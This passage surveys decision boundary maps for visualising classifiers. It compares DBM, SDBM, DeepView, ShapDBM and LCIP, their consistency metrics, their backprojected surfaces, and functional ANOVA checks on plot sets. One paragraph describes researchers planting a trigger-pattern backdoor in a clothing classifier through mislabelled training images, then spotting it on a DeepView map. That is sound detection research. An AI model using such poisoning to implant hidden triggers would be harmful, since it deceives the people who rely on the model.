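The decision boundary maps (DBM) method keeps the projection and its inverse separate, so an analyst can use any projection. The inverse is now usually a neural network called NNInv. An older inverse, iLAMP, averages the feature vectors of nearby cases on the map.

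SDBM (supervised decision boundary maps) trains both mappings together in one neural network. The first half of the network compresses each feature vector to two coordinates, and the second half expands them back into a feature vector. Training penalises errors in the reconstructed features and in the predicted class. The class penalty pulls cases of the same class together.

DeepView, which Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019), in *DeepView*, developed for neural networks, builds the model's predictions into the distances between cases. It divides the straight line between two cases into short steps and adds up

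(1 − λ)·(change in class probabilities) + λ·(distance in the features)

over the steps, with λ = 0.65 in their experiments. The change in class probabilities is a standard distance between distributions, the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0.83 between complete certainty about one class and complete certainty about another, so crossing from one to the other adds at least 0.29 to the total. If a line runs from one ship to another through a region that the model classifies as cars, it pays this cost twice, even though both ends have the same class. UMAP then projects the cases using these distances. For the inverse, DeepView learns one feature vector per case and takes a weighted average of them at each pixel, with larger weights for cases closer on the map.

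| | DBM | SDBM | DeepView |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | Any, usually UMAP or t-SNE | First half of a network trained with class labels | UMAP with distances that include the model's predictions |
| Inverse projection | Separate neural network | Second half of the same network | Weighted average of learned feature vectors |
| Typical look | Irregular zones, with some islands that contain no cases | Smooth, star-shaped zones | Rounded zones with breaks in the boundaries |

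Oliveira and colleagues report that SDBM drew a 300-by-300 map for data with 500 features in about 7 seconds, while DBM with iLAMP took about 5 minutes. Wang found that DBM with NNInv drew maps about as fast as SDBM, whose training took less than 10 seconds on average. DeepView is much slower because it computes a distance for every pair of cases, or about 12.5 million pairs for 5,000 cases, and each distance requires several predictions. For a support vector machine on 5,000 cases with 500 features, the preparation alone took more than 2.7 hours. DeepView also failed to draw maps larger than 150 by 150 pixels in these tests.

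The extra computation can be worthwhile for images. Schulz and colleagues used DeepView to map 300 test images from CIFAR-10, then tried to predict the class the network gave each image from its five nearest neighbours on the map. This worked for 96.3 percent of the images, compared with 18.3 percent on an ordinary UMAP plot. DeepView's score is high partly because its distances already include the network's predictions, but the ordinary plot's low score shows that it is almost useless for this classifier.

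In another test, Schulz and colleagues planted a backdoor in a network that classifies clothing by adding a small pattern to some training images and mislabelling them. The network was still 90 percent accurate on clean images. On the DeepView map, some supposed trousers lay suspiciously close to the bags. Images generated there by the inverse projection showed bags with the pattern in one corner, and the network classified them as trousers. Finding an unknown backdoor would be harder, because Schulz and colleagues knew this one existed and 20 of the 600 images on the map contained the pattern.

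### Measuring whether a map agrees with its model

A natural test is to send each real case on a round trip. The projection gives it a position, the inverse projection turns the position back into a feature vector, and the model classifies the result. If x is the case and y its true label, three scores follow:

| Score | Share of cases for which |
|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | f(x) = y |
| Map accuracy | f(P⁻¹(P(x))) = y |
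| Data consistency | f(P⁻¹(P(x))) = f(x) |

Map accuracy reflects both the model's errors and the map's. If a model classifies 80 percent of cases correctly and its map reproduces every prediction, map accuracy is 80 percent and data consistency is 100 percent. Data consistency is the better measure of how well the map represents the model.

Map precision and recall apply the same idea to single classes. Precision is the share of cases on a class's colour that belong to that class, and recall is the share of the class's cases that lie on its colour. Low precision with high recall means the class's zone is too large.

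The PCA map of the worked example has a data consistency of 85 percent. Using the model's own predictions as labels, the map has a precision of 65 percent and a recall of 73 percent for the negative class. The narrow negative band is in roughly the right place, but the model classifies about a third of the cases inside it as positive.

The round-trip error, which measures the distance between x and P⁻¹(P(x)), can be a poor guide to the quality of a map. In the worked example, the mean squared error is 1.1, of which 1.0 comes from a dummy direction that has no effect on the prediction. The other 0.1 comes from x1 − x2 and causes all the wrong colours.

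Most pixels have no real case on them, so the scores above don't cover them. Map consistency tests each pixel by sending its artificial case on another round trip and checking whether the class stays the same. This requires a projection that can place new cases, which basic t-SNE can't do. Class stability repeats the round trip up to ten times and counts the trips before the class changes.

Schulz and colleagues instead hold back some cases when they fit the map. DeepView's consistency on CIFAR-10 was 99.5 percent for the images used in fitting and 83.3 percent for those held back. For the clothing images, the two figures were 98.6 and 95.0 percent. The lower figures are more relevant to the areas between the points, which a decision map is meant to show.

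A map that matches its classifier well on average can also match it poorly on new data. Wang mapped a support vector machine that identifies the type of ore deposit from 11 trace elements in pyrite, an iron mineral. On test data, the classifier's accuracy was 91 percent, the map accuracy 88 percent and the consistency 90 percent. Wang then applied the classifier and the map to 110 samples from a gold deposit that was not in the data. In one group of 41 samples, the classifier assigned 23 to a class called Carlin and none to the sedimentary class, whereas the map placed 6 in its Carlin zone and 19 in its sedimentary zone. Over all 110 samples, the published counts imply that the map's colour differed from the classifier's prediction for at least 26, or 24 percent. Wang notes that many of them were close to boundaries, where a small shift on the map can change the class.

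The same study partly restores the meaning of the axes. Wang drew a copy of the map for each trace element and coloured each pixel by the amount of that element in its feature vector. The area with more than 1,000 parts per million of nickel closely matched the zone for magmatic nickel and copper deposits, but the zinc bands matched few of the zones. Reading one copy per feature is easy for 11 features but impractical for hundreds.

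### The 2023 comparison

Wang, Machado dos Reis and Telea (2023), in *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models*, tested DBM, SDBM and DeepView with four classifiers: logistic regression, a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine. No method did best on every measure, and the ranking changed with the data:

- On sensor data from smartphones, SDBM and DeepView had similar scores and DBM was slightly behind.
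- On handwritten digits, DBM had the highest scores, although it makes no use of class labels.
- On images of clothing, SDBM was best overall. DeepView came close at the real cases but was much worse between them.
- On news reports with 5,000 features, DeepView was best and DBM failed.

DeepView was too slow to produce results with the support vector machine on these data. Its scores also fell more from training to test data than those of the other methods.

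SDBM drew the smoothest maps but had the lowest class stability. Even on an easy artificial data set with five well-separated groups, its class stability was 0.80, compared with 0.99 for DBM and DeepView, although all three methods placed every test case on the right colour. Maps can therefore score perfectly at the test cases but differ in the areas between them.

Maps of random forests generally scored lower than those of the other classifiers, especially on the digits. Two classifiers with the same accuracy may therefore have maps of very different quality, so an analyst should check the consistency of both maps before interpreting differences in their zones.

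Wang and colleagues turned their results into a workflow for choosing a method:

1. If the analyst already has a preferred projection, use DBM, the only one of the three that accepts it.
2. Otherwise, rule out DeepView if speed matters and the data set is large.
3. Rule out DeepView if the map has to be smooth.
4. For the remaining methods, compute classifier accuracy, map accuracy and data consistency, and choose the combination with the best scores.
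5. Use maps of distance, stability and smoothness to find the areas where the chosen map is unreliable.

The fourth step also lets the analyst choose between classifiers, but the analyst could then pick one that is easy to draw over one that is slightly more accurate. Choosing the classifier first and then looking for its best map is safer.

### Drawing the map faster

A map of 256 by 256 pixels needs 65,536 inverse projections and predictions. FastDBM, which Wang describes, avoids most of them because neighbouring pixels usually have the same class. It starts with a coarse grid of blocks and classifies only the centre of each one. If a block has the same class as its neighbours, FastDBM fills it with the colour for that class. Otherwise, it splits the block into four and repeats the comparison, down to single pixels if necessary.

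On a map of handwritten digits, this procedure gave the wrong colour to 0.001 percent of the pixels. A cruder version, which estimates the model's confidence between the centres of the first blocks, got between 1.5 and 6 percent wrong. The splitting method can still miss an island inside a large zone if the island is smaller than a starting block. With eight blocks along each side, a starting block is 32 pixels wide. Smaller starting blocks reduce this risk.

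Speed also makes it easier to compare models. *UnProjection* (2021), an early study of uses for inverse projections, describes a single map of nine classifiers. Red and blue stand for the two classes, and the colour fades where the classifiers disagree. Pointing at a pale area shows the artificial case at that point, which can suggest what makes such cases difficult.

### Projecting Shapley values instead of features

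DBM with t-SNE or UMAP places cases by their features, so two photographs of the same digit can be far apart because one is bright and the other dark. *ShapDBM* (Watkin, Archambault and Telea, 2026) instead projects each case's Shapley values, to bring cases that the model treats alike close together. The classifier can't process Shapley values, so *ShapDBM* trains an inverse projection, NNInv, to reconstruct each image from its position on the Shapley map.

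They compared these maps with ordinary ones on three image datasets, using t-SNE and a convolutional neural network each time: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-4 (the aeroplanes, cats, deer and ships from CIFAR-10). Their "map accuracy" uses the model's predictions as labels, so it corresponds to what Wang calls data consistency.

| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-4 |
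|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | 99.6% | 95.3% | 89.9% |
| Map accuracy, features | 96.8% | 25.3% | 49.4% |
| Map accuracy, Shapley values | 91.8% | 85.4% | 44.4% |
| Average precision, features | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Average precision, Shapley values | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Average recall, features | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Average recall, Shapley values | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.44 |

On SVHN, the ordinary map showed the wrong class for three out of four images, and the new one for about one in seven. On MNIST, where the ordinary map was already good, Shapley values made it slightly worse. Many of the images of 3s fell in the area coloured for 8.

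On CIFAR-4, map accuracy fell by five points. Watkin and colleagues still consider the Shapley map better because its zones are clearer and less fragmented. That is hard to accept when more than half of the images lie on the wrong colour, and the zones look tidier partly because one class covers areas that belong to others. The zone for ships, for example, contained 94 percent of the images that the network classified as ships, but only 33 percent of the images in the zone were classified as ships. On the full CIFAR-10 data, the maps from early attempts were less than 20 percent accurate.

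The inverse projection seems to be the bottleneck. For CIFAR-4, neither version produced images that resembled the originals. For SVHN, the images reconstructed from Shapley positions had muted colours but more recognisable digits. Watkin and colleagues argue that poor reconstructions are not a problem because they test the model farther from the data. But such images are extrapolations, and a network's prediction for a blurred shape is weak evidence of how it classifies real photographs.

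Computing the Shapley values took about 21 hours for SVHN, 16 for MNIST and 5 for CIFAR-4. But a sample can be enough. With 10,000 SVHN images, the whole process took about 3 hours and the map accuracy was 86.2 percent, slightly higher than with the full data set.

### A change to the training data

The SVHN map also suggested a way to improve the classifier. The digits 3 and 7 each had several separate zones, and Watkin and colleagues found that images from different zones differed in brightness. Some zones contained light digits on a dark background and others dark digits on a light one. The 3s also had a zone for grey images. In the scatterplot of the same Shapley values, only two groups of 3s were visible because points drawn later covered earlier ones.

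The network had apparently learned the light and dark versions of these digits separately. Watkin and colleagues therefore processed the 3s and 7s with a Sobel filter, which keeps the edges in an image and removes the overall brightness, and trained a network on the result. Its accuracy was 1.3 percentage points higher. In an earlier study, filtering all ten digits had raised accuracy by 0.65 points.

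It is unclear how much of this gain would carry over to practice. Choosing which images to filter requires knowing which ones show a 3 or a 7, which is what the classifier is supposed to determine. Watkin and colleagues do not explain how they treated the test images. If they filtered the 3s and 7s there too, the filter itself would reveal that an image shows one of these two digits, inflating the accuracy. If they left the test images unfiltered, the network would have been tested on 3s and 7s unlike those it was trained on. A fair test would apply the same filter to every image, or use a first classifier to choose which images to filter.

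### Fragmented maps of intact classifiers

The many small islands in the ordinary SVHN map are mainly a fault of the map, though they make the classifier's predictions look random. The network is 95.3 percent accurate, and the classes shown on the map usually differ from its predictions.

Rodrigues and colleagues give three explanations for an island. The projection may have placed a case near dissimilar ones, the model may have correctly learned a small exception, or the model may have made a mistake. Marking the misclassified cases helps to identify islands caused by mistakes, but only where the true labels are available.

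They also ran an experiment to separate the projection's effect on the map from the classifier's. They trained four classifiers to distinguish T-shirts from ankle boots, two classes that a flat boundary can separate, and drew maps with 28 projections. All four classifiers were almost perfect, so each map should have had two compact zones with a simple boundary between them. t-SNE and UMAP came close to this, while random projections and several other methods produced ragged or broken zones. With ten kinds of clothing, the maps from any one projection looked similar for all four classifiers. A pattern that appears in the maps of very different classifiers is more likely to come from the projection or the data than from any of the models.

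Logistic regression is a useful control because its boundaries are flat and each of its classes occupies a single connected region. Many scattered islands on its map therefore suggest a problem with the map rather than the classifier. Oliveira and colleagues found this kind of noise in DBM maps of logistic regression for the clothing and smartphone data.

In the worked example, a connected positive zone appears on the PCA map as two separate bands with a negative band between them. A path from (−1, −1) to (1, −1) and then to (1, 1) connects the two positive bands, and f never falls below 0.5 along it. The map does not show this connection because it covers only the diagonal of the (x1, x2) plane, and the path leaves the diagonal. The path also passes through a region with practically no data, so the gap between the bands does describe how f behaves near the real cases.

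The map is wrong in the opposite way for the negative class. It shows only one of the class's two separate regions, which lie on either side of the line x2 = −1, where f is always 0.5.

To check whether an island is really separate from the main zone of its class, an analyst can request predictions along a straight line between them in the feature space. If the predicted class never changes, the two are connected and the gap on the map is an artefact. If it does change, another path may still connect them, as in the worked example, where the straight line from (−1, −1) to (1, 1) crosses the negative region.

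It is easier to remove fragments from a map than to explain them. Rodrigues and colleagues check how many of each case's neighbours in the projection are also its neighbours in the original data, and drop the worst 15 to 20 percent of cases before drawing the map. The boundaries become smoother and many islands disappear, while the large zones keep their shape. But a rare group that the model treats differently could also disappear. SDBM and DeepView reduce fragmentation by using class information in the projection, which also makes tidy zones more likely whether or not the model has them. Smooth maps therefore need the same consistency check as ragged ones.

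### What a map for regression would need

Only the colouring step of the procedure requires classes. For a regression model, a continuous colour scale could show the prediction at each pixel. Wang's definition allows a map to show any quantity computable from a pixel's feature vector, and an extended version of FastDBM already maps continuous quantities such as distance to the boundary.

Whether the projection has to change for regression depends on the method. DBM would work unchanged, and Shapley values can also be computed for regression models. SDBM would need a numerical target instead of class labels, and DeepView would have to use the change in the prediction instead of the change in class probabilities.

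The comparison by Wang and colleagues and the experiments with SDBM, DeepView and ShapDBM all used classifiers, so they do not show how accurate a regression map would be. Wang's thesis lists visualising regression models as future work. The interpolated surfaces of Bi and colleagues, which show predicted risk over a plane, are closely related to regression maps.

Testing a regression map would also require a different score, since two continuous predictions are rarely identical. One option is the mean squared difference between f(x) and f(P⁻¹(P(x))), divided by the variance of the predictions. For the PCA map in the worked example, this score is 1.9 percent. The typical error is 0.32, which is small compared with the predictions' standard deviation of 2.26. The decision map based on the same projection gives 15 percent of the cases the wrong class, because f is close to zero for many cases,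 and a small error there can change its sign.

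## What a decision map covers and what it misses

Each pixel of a decision map corresponds to a feature vector, and together these vectors form the backprojected surface. With ten features, this surface leaves out almost all of the feature space. A boundary on the map therefore depends on where the surface lies as well as on the classifier.

### Why a map from a plane reaches only a surface

An inverse projection takes two map coordinates and returns n features. If it is smooth, a small step on the map, h to the right and k upwards, changes the feature vector by approximately

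h·a + k·b

where a and b list how fast each feature changes in the two directions at that pixel. All small steps from the pixel combine the same two directions, so the map covers a small flat patch there and misses the other n − 2 directions. The patches join into a surface that can bend through many dimensions but remains two-dimensional. A higher resolution only adds more points on the same surface.

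A classifier's boundary normally has one dimension fewer than the feature space, so with ten features it has nine. The surface shown in a decision map typically crosses this boundary along a curve, which appears as a line on the map. The flat cross-sections used for image classifiers also cut through the feature space, but an analyst can choose their position. A decision map's surface is curved, and the projection and its inverse determine where it lies.

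This argument depends on smoothness. Wang and Telea point out that a continuous but infinitely jagged curve, such as the one Peano described in 1890, can fill a whole square. In principle, a mapping from two dimensions could therefore cover a higher-dimensional space. Existing inverse projections can't do this because they combine functions that are at least piecewise differentiable. However, it was unclear how close a complicated neural network could come to doing so.

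### The same limit one dimension down

Without its dummy features, the worked example, f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2²/2 + x1·x2, has two features, so a map with a single axis shows the same limit. The first principal component accounts for 95 percent of the features' variance, and a case's position on it depends only on the mean of its features, m = (x1 + x2)/2. The inverse maps that position to the point (m, m), where f = m + 1.5·m². The inverse for the PCA map with the dummies also returns only points with x1 = x2.

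Suppose a classifier labels a prediction "high" if it is above the mean of 1.4 and "low" otherwise. The map then reads high, low, high from left to right, with boundaries at m = −1.36 and m = 0.69. The true boundary is two curves in the plane, and the map shows one point of each.

The point (3, −1) has a mean of 1, so it lands where the map shows 2.5 (high), but its true value is 0.5 (low). No realistic sample contains a case near (3, −1), and the map gives the wrong class for only about 3 percent of cases drawn from the feature distribution.

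These errors are not spread evenly. If d = x1 − x2 is the part that the projection discards, then

f = m + 1.5·m² + d·(1 − m)/2 − d²/8

The map sets d to zero, but in the data d has a standard deviation of 0.45. The true boundaries move as d changes:

| Boundary | d = −0.45 | d = 0 (the map) | d = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1.53 | −1.36 | −1.19 |
| Right | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

On the right, the true curve crosses the line x1 = x2 almost at a right angle, so its position hardly depends on d. On the left, it crosses at a slant, and about four fifths of the wrong labels occur there. The two boundaries look equally sharp on the map. The 95 percent figure doesn't reflect this difference because it describes the features, not the classifier.

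### Six classifiers in three dimensions

With three features, one picture can still show both the surface and the true boundary. Wang and Telea used three measurements of 100 iris flowers from two species to train six classifiers: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest, a neural network, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. They computed each classifier's predictions on a grid of 150 × 150 × 150 points to show its true class regions as coloured volumes. They then drew the surfaces behind the DBM, SDBM and DeepView maps in the same space.

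Every map corresponded to a surface that ran through the data and cut the true boundary roughly at a right angle. The maps conveyed the general character of the boundaries well. They correctly showed smoother boundaries for logistic regression, the support vector machine and the neural network than for the other three models. However, the decision tree assigned one species to two separate boxes, and only the DBM map showed two zones for that species.

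In 2025, Wang and Telea extended the test to six inverse projections in *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*. For DBM, they replaced UMAP with MDS. This time none of the six maps showed both boxes, so even a whole region of a simple classifier can vanish from the map when the analyst changes the projection.

### Counting dimensions in larger data sets

Nobody can look at the surface when there are hundreds of features. Wang and Telea therefore estimated its local intrinsic dimensionality, the number of directions in which neighbouring points spread out. For each point, their 2024 estimator takes the 120 nearest neighbours, runs a PCA on them, and finds the smallest d for which

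(λ₁ + … + λ_d) / (λ₁ + … + λₙ) > 0.95

where the λ are the variances along the components, largest first. On a smooth surface the answer is 2, provided that the neighbourhood is small enough to be nearly flat.

They applied the estimator to the original cases, to the same cases after projecting them onto the map and back, and to the feature vectors for the pixels of a 500-by-500 grid. Each of the five data sets had 5,000 cases. Three were synthetic, with ten clusters that spread equally in all directions.

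| Data | Features | Original cases | DBM round trip | SDBM round trip | DeepView round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 10 | 9.67 | 2.37 | 2.07 | 3.74 |
| Clusters | 30 | 26.05 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.58 |
| Clusters | 100 | 66.13 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.67 |
| Smartphone sensors | 561 | 54.01 | 2.94 | 2.02 | 6.85 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 53.33 | 3.85 | 1.96 | 6.02 |

On the pixel grid, the estimates for DBM and SDBM were 2 almost everywhere. Those for DeepView averaged 2.20, with peaks of up to 9 near the cases in the sensor data. These peaks arose because the grid was too coarse. DeepView's surface bends so sharply that 120 neighbouring pixels covered several bends at once. When Wang and Telea placed a finer grid over small areas with high values, the estimates there fell to about 2.

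The figures for the original cases are less certain. In 2025, Wang and Telea switched to counting the directions that each carry at least 1 percent of the variance, which lowered the estimate for the digits from 53 to 20 and the one for the sensor data from 54 to 25. The estimate for the 100-dimensional clusters was 40, probably because an average direction there carries 1 percent, so the rule excludes any direction even slightly below average. The choice of rule does not affect the result for the maps, since the pixels of DBM and SDBM scored 2 almost everywhere under both.

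A high estimate does not prove good coverage either. An inverse projection called iMDS, which computes a feature vector from its distances to randomly chosen cases, had an estimate of 10.0 on the ten-dimensional clusters, the same as the data. But the digits it reconstructed were noise, with a mean squared error of about 619,000, compared with 0.04 for DBM. Wang and Telea found that its surface was essentially a plane with large random jitter, and jitter in every direction raises the estimate without bringing the surface closer to the data.

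Letting DBM and SDBM keep up to 25 coordinates instead of two reduced the errors, but the dimensionality of the round-trip data levelled off at about 10 to 20 for DBM and about 5 for SDBM. These methods therefore lose information even when they are not limited to two dimensions.

### Smooth surfaces and close ones

A surface that passes through thousands of scattered cases has to bend sharply, while a smooth one has to miss many of them. The 2025 study measured closeness by the round-trip error and smoothness with a gradient map, a technique that *UnProjection* introduced for finding artefacts. At each pixel, the gradient map shows

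G = √(‖(right − left)/2‖² + ‖(above − below)/2‖²)

where the four words stand for the feature vectors of the adjacent pixels. If G is large, a step of one pixel on the map is a long jump in the feature space.

DBM and SDBM had the smoothest surfaces, but these did not pass through all the cases. DeepView came somewhat closer, and iLAMP passes through every case by design. The DeepView and iLAMP surfaces were made up of nearly flat facets, separated by sharp creases or gaps along the lines connecting neighbouring cases.

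The trade-off between smoothness and closeness to the cases is not strict. An inverse projection based on radial basis functions (RBF) interpolates with smooth functions centred on the cases. Its surface also passes through every case, yet is fairly smooth except close to them. DeepView's surface is creased but only a little closer to the cases, with an error of 0.029 on the digits compared with 0.037 for DBM and 0.053 for SDBM.

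A crumpled surface can make a simple classifier look complex. Logistic regression has a flat boundary, but it looked ragged on the DeepView and iLAMP maps of the iris data. In the worked example, suppose the map's line zigzags between d = 0.45 and d = −0.45 to get closer to the cases. Between m = −1.53 and m = −1.19, the points with d = 0.45 are high and those with d = −0.45 are low, so the map switches class with every swing, even though the true boundary there is a single smooth curve.

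Crumpled surfaces also make maps unstable, because a small change in the classifier can shift many of the places where its boundary meets the surface. Wang and Telea therefore recommend DBM, SDBM or UMAP with RBF, and advise against DeepView and iLAMP. Their advice assumes that the true boundaries are fairly simple, which they could check directly only for the iris classifiers. If a boundary is intricate, a smooth surface might cross it in too few places to show how intricate it is.

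### Whether distance from the data is a fault

Wang and Telea (2024) see uses for both kinds of surface. A surface close to the cases shows how a classifier interpolates between them, and one farther away shows how it extrapolates. Watkin and colleagues accept the poor reconstructions behind their Shapley-based maps because they consider distance a benefit. They think a decision map should show the model's behaviour rather than reproduce the data, and that sampling tightly around the training cases is less informative.

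This reasoning makes sense for someone looking for unexpected behaviour, but only if the distant feature vectors are inputs that matter to someone, which Watkin and colleagues do not show. An inverse projection that minimises squared error tends to return the average of the cases that share a location. In the worked example, (m, m) is the average of all cases with mean m. Averaging photographs blurs them, which fits the muted colours and missing shapes in Watkin and colleagues' reconstructions. The surface therefore probably runs through blends of training images, not through a wider range of possible photographs. Moving the surface away from the data also changes which inputs the map covers, but the map still covers only two dimensions.

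The 2025 paper by Wang and Telea takes nearly the opposite view, that a large round-trip error probably makes a map meaningless. The noise from iMDS supports this in an extreme case. When the error is less extreme, an analyst cannot tell from its size alone whether the surface is a useful way to explore unfamiliar inputs or the inverse projection has failed. It helps to look at the reconstructions if the data are images, or to check whether the feature values could occur together if the data are tables.

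### A surface that the user can move

Wang, Dennig and colleagues (2026), in *LCIP*, replace the fixed surface with one that the user controls. LCIP stands for loss-controlled inverse projection, where the loss is the information that the projection discards. The method works with any projection and trains three neural networks:

- The encoder reads a case's full feature vector and returns a code of 16 numbers.
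- The decoder takes the case's position on the map together with its code and rebuilds the feature vector.
- The adversarial network tries to predict the position from the code alone.

The adversarial network learns to make its own error small, while the encoder and decoder minimise

reconstruction error − λ·(error of the adversarial network)

with λ between 0.01 and 0.1 in their experiments. The encoder therefore learns a code that helps to rebuild the features but gives away little about the position, so the code holds mainly what the projection lost. In the worked example, an ideal code would be d, which is independent of m.

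A blank pixel has no case to encode, so LCIP interpolates its code from the cases on the map. Without further input, this gives a fixed surface like any other. To move it, the user picks a source location on the map and a target case from the data. The code at a pixel then changes by

α · exp(−r²/(2σ²)) · (target's code − source's code)

where r is the pixel's distance from the source. The pull α sets how far the surface moves towards the target, and a negative value pushes it away. The radius σ sets how much of the map moves along.

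Suppose the source in the worked example is m = 1 and the target is the point (3, −1), whose code is d = 4. With α = 0.5, the source stands for (2, 0) instead of (1, 1), and the prediction falls from 2.5 to 2. At α = 0.74, the prediction drops below 1.4 and the map changes colour. At α = 1, the source stands for (3, −1) and shows the true value of 0.5. With σ = 0.5, a pixel at m = 1.5 moves only 61 percent as far as the source.

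The adversarial training separated the code from the position. On handwritten digits with UMAP, a second network trying to predict position from the code explained only 3 percent of the variance, compared with 90 percent without the adversarial network. The separation was weaker on clothing images with UMAP, where the code explained 20 percent of the variance. Without any pull, LCIP's errors on test data were similar to those of iLAMP, RBF and NNInv, and its gradients were the smallest on every data set.

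To measure how much of the space a map covers, Wang and colleagues counted the directions that carry at least 5 percent of the local variance. They found about 2 for a single surface and about 3 when they pooled 50 surfaces with pulls between 0 and 0.2 towards one target. This increase is expected from one slider, because each setting still produces a surface and changing the setting moves that surface in one more direction. More targets should add more directions, but in data with hundreds of features the user would still see only a small part of the space.

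There is little evidence that LCIP helps people to understand classifiers. Wang and colleagues give one example, a network with three features and six classes, in which moving the surface to either side revealed different class regions. Their study with 15 participants was about editing images of animal faces. Participants correctly told generated faces from real ones only 40 percent of the time, partly because of StyleGAN2, the image generator whose internal codes served as the features. All participants managed to transfer a dog's smile to other dogs, but they generally failed to transfer it to cats. Wang and colleagues suspect that a smiling cat lies outside the convex hull of the data, which LCIP cannot leave. They also cannot say in general what LCIP's latent code will control, because that depends on what information the projection loses.

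### Checks before trusting a boundary

A jagged boundary may come from the map rather than the classifier, so the first step is to check the map. In *MultiInv*, Blumberg, Wang and colleagues (2025) test their own maps on classifiers that should have fairly smooth boundaries. Logistic regression, the control for scattered islands, can therefore also show whether the map's surface is crumpled. This check works for DBM, which uses the same surface for every classifier, but less well for DeepView, whose surface changes with the classifier.

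A gradient map shows how precisely a reader can locate the decision boundary. In Wang and Telea's maps, the high gradients of DBM and SDBM lay mostly along the decision boundaries, where a few pixels cover a long stretch of the feature space. Small bends in the drawn boundary therefore mean little.

Low gradients do not guarantee an accurate decision map. One version of MultiInv, an extension of iMDS, computes every feature vector from its distances to nearly the same set of reference cases. For a PCA plot of ten-dimensional clusters, this version had low, even gradients and the smallest round-trip error of the six versions tested, but its decision map assigned most locations to the wrong cluster.

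It is therefore worth comparing the map with the model's predictions for real cases, especially those close to the boundary. In the worked example, the map is right for 97 percent of cases overall. It is wrong for about 4 percent of cases within 0.2 of the right-hand boundary, but for nearly 30 percent of those within 0.2 of the left-hand boundary.

If few real cases lie near the boundary, the analyst can test points just off the surface. The difference between a real case and its round-trip version is what the map left out. The analyst adds such differences to the feature vectors beside the boundary and requests new predictions to see how far the boundary moves. In the worked example, the differences correspond to values of d, so the test would reveal the large shifts on the left and the small ones on the right. With high-dimensional data, differences from nearby cases are safest, because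 others may produce unrealistic combinations of feature values.

A second map made with a different projection or inverse is a further check. A zone that appears on both maps is less likely to be an artifact of one surface, but a zone that appears on only one may still be real, as the decision tree's second box was. Querying the model directly in that zone can settle whether it is.

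## Choosing a set of plots that represents the model

Every plot leaves out part of the model, so analysts usually draw several. They can measure whether the set is adequate. If the plots contain everything that matters, a reader who knows a case's feature values can estimate the model's prediction from the plots alone. Britton compared VINE with PD curves in this way. The functional ANOVA, a standard method of splitting a function into parts, provides a general version of this test.

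### Splitting the response surface into terms

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) writes the response surface as

f(x) = f₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σⱼ<ₖ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + …

where f₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is the main effect of one feature, and each fⱼₖ is the interaction of two. The sum continues up to a term that contains all the features. With ten features there are 10 curves, 45 two-feature surfaces and 968 terms that no single flat plot can show. A short series of plots can represent the model only if those 968 terms are small.

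The formula alone does not determine the terms. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues) points out that effects can move between main effects and interactions without changing any prediction. For example, x1·x2 equals (x1 + 5)·x2 − 5·x2, so the same function can have a steep main effect for x2 or none. Functional ANOVA removes this ambiguity by allowing an interaction to contain only what the simpler terms cannot represent.

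With independent features, the terms are then uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the prediction. If x1 and x2 were independent in the worked example, f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2²/2 + x1·x2, the total variance would be 2.5. The main effect of x1 and the interaction would each account for 40 percent of it, and the main effect of x2 for 20 percent. The main effects would also equal the centred PD curves. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2023) proposes a different rule for determining the terms, under which each feature's PD curve always equals its main effect plus the constant.

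Correlated features make the split harder, because two main effects can overlap. Giles Hooker, who later studied extrapolation in PD with Mentch, extended functional ANOVA to this case in 2007. In his version, the interaction of x1 and x2 must be uncorrelated with every function of x1 alone and every function of x2 alone, but the two main effects may be correlated with each other. For the worked example with its correlation of 0.9, the interaction is

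x1·x2 − 0.497·(x1² + x2²) + 0.094

Its variance is 0.02, or 0.4 percent of the total. The product x1·x2 has almost vanished because it equals (x1² + x2²)/2 − (x1 − x2)²/2, and x1 − x2 is small wherever there are data.

Apley and Zhu consider this decomposition impractical for plotting black-box models because it requires estimating the joint density of all the features, which is difficult in many dimensions. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) remove one obstacle by constructing an explicit set of building-block functions adapted to the feature distribution, so that the terms can be found by estimating coefficients.

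### The share of variance that the plots reproduce

The test needs no special decomposition. The analyst adds the centred plotted effects to the mean prediction, uses the sum g as a substitute for the model, and computes

share reproduced = 1 − Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − f̄)²

where f̄ is the mean prediction. This is the familiar R² of regression, with the model's predictions in place of the true targets. A poor model can therefore score 100 percent, because the share measures only how well the plots describe the model.

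| Plots of the worked example | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Two PD curves | 64.6% | 60% |
| Two ALE curves | 99.3% | 60% |
| Best possible pair of curves | 99.6% | 60% |
| Two marginal plots | 31.2% | 60% |

The PD curves entirely miss x1·x2, which has a variance of 1.81. The ALE curves capture nearly all of it in their curvature, leaving a typical error of 0.19, compared with a standard deviation of 2.26 for the predictions. The marginal plots do badly because each one already includes much of the other feature's effect, so adding them counts it twice.

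Plots can reproduce a high share of the variance without showing how the model works. The marginal plot of x2 alone reproduces 92.6 percent, far more than the two PD curves together, yet a marginal plot can score well even for a feature that the model ignores. The test can therefore help decide whether there are enough plots of a suitable kind, but not which kind to use.

The share of 99.3 percent does not hold everywhere either. At (2, −2), the ALE curves add up to 7.6, but the model predicts 0. This error hardly affects the share because practically no cases lie there. If the same model is later applied to people for whom x1 and x2 are uncorrelated, the old ALE curves and the old mean give a share of −5 percent, which is worse than predicting a constant. Redrawing the curves for the new population raises the share to 60 percent, the most that any pair of curves can reach.

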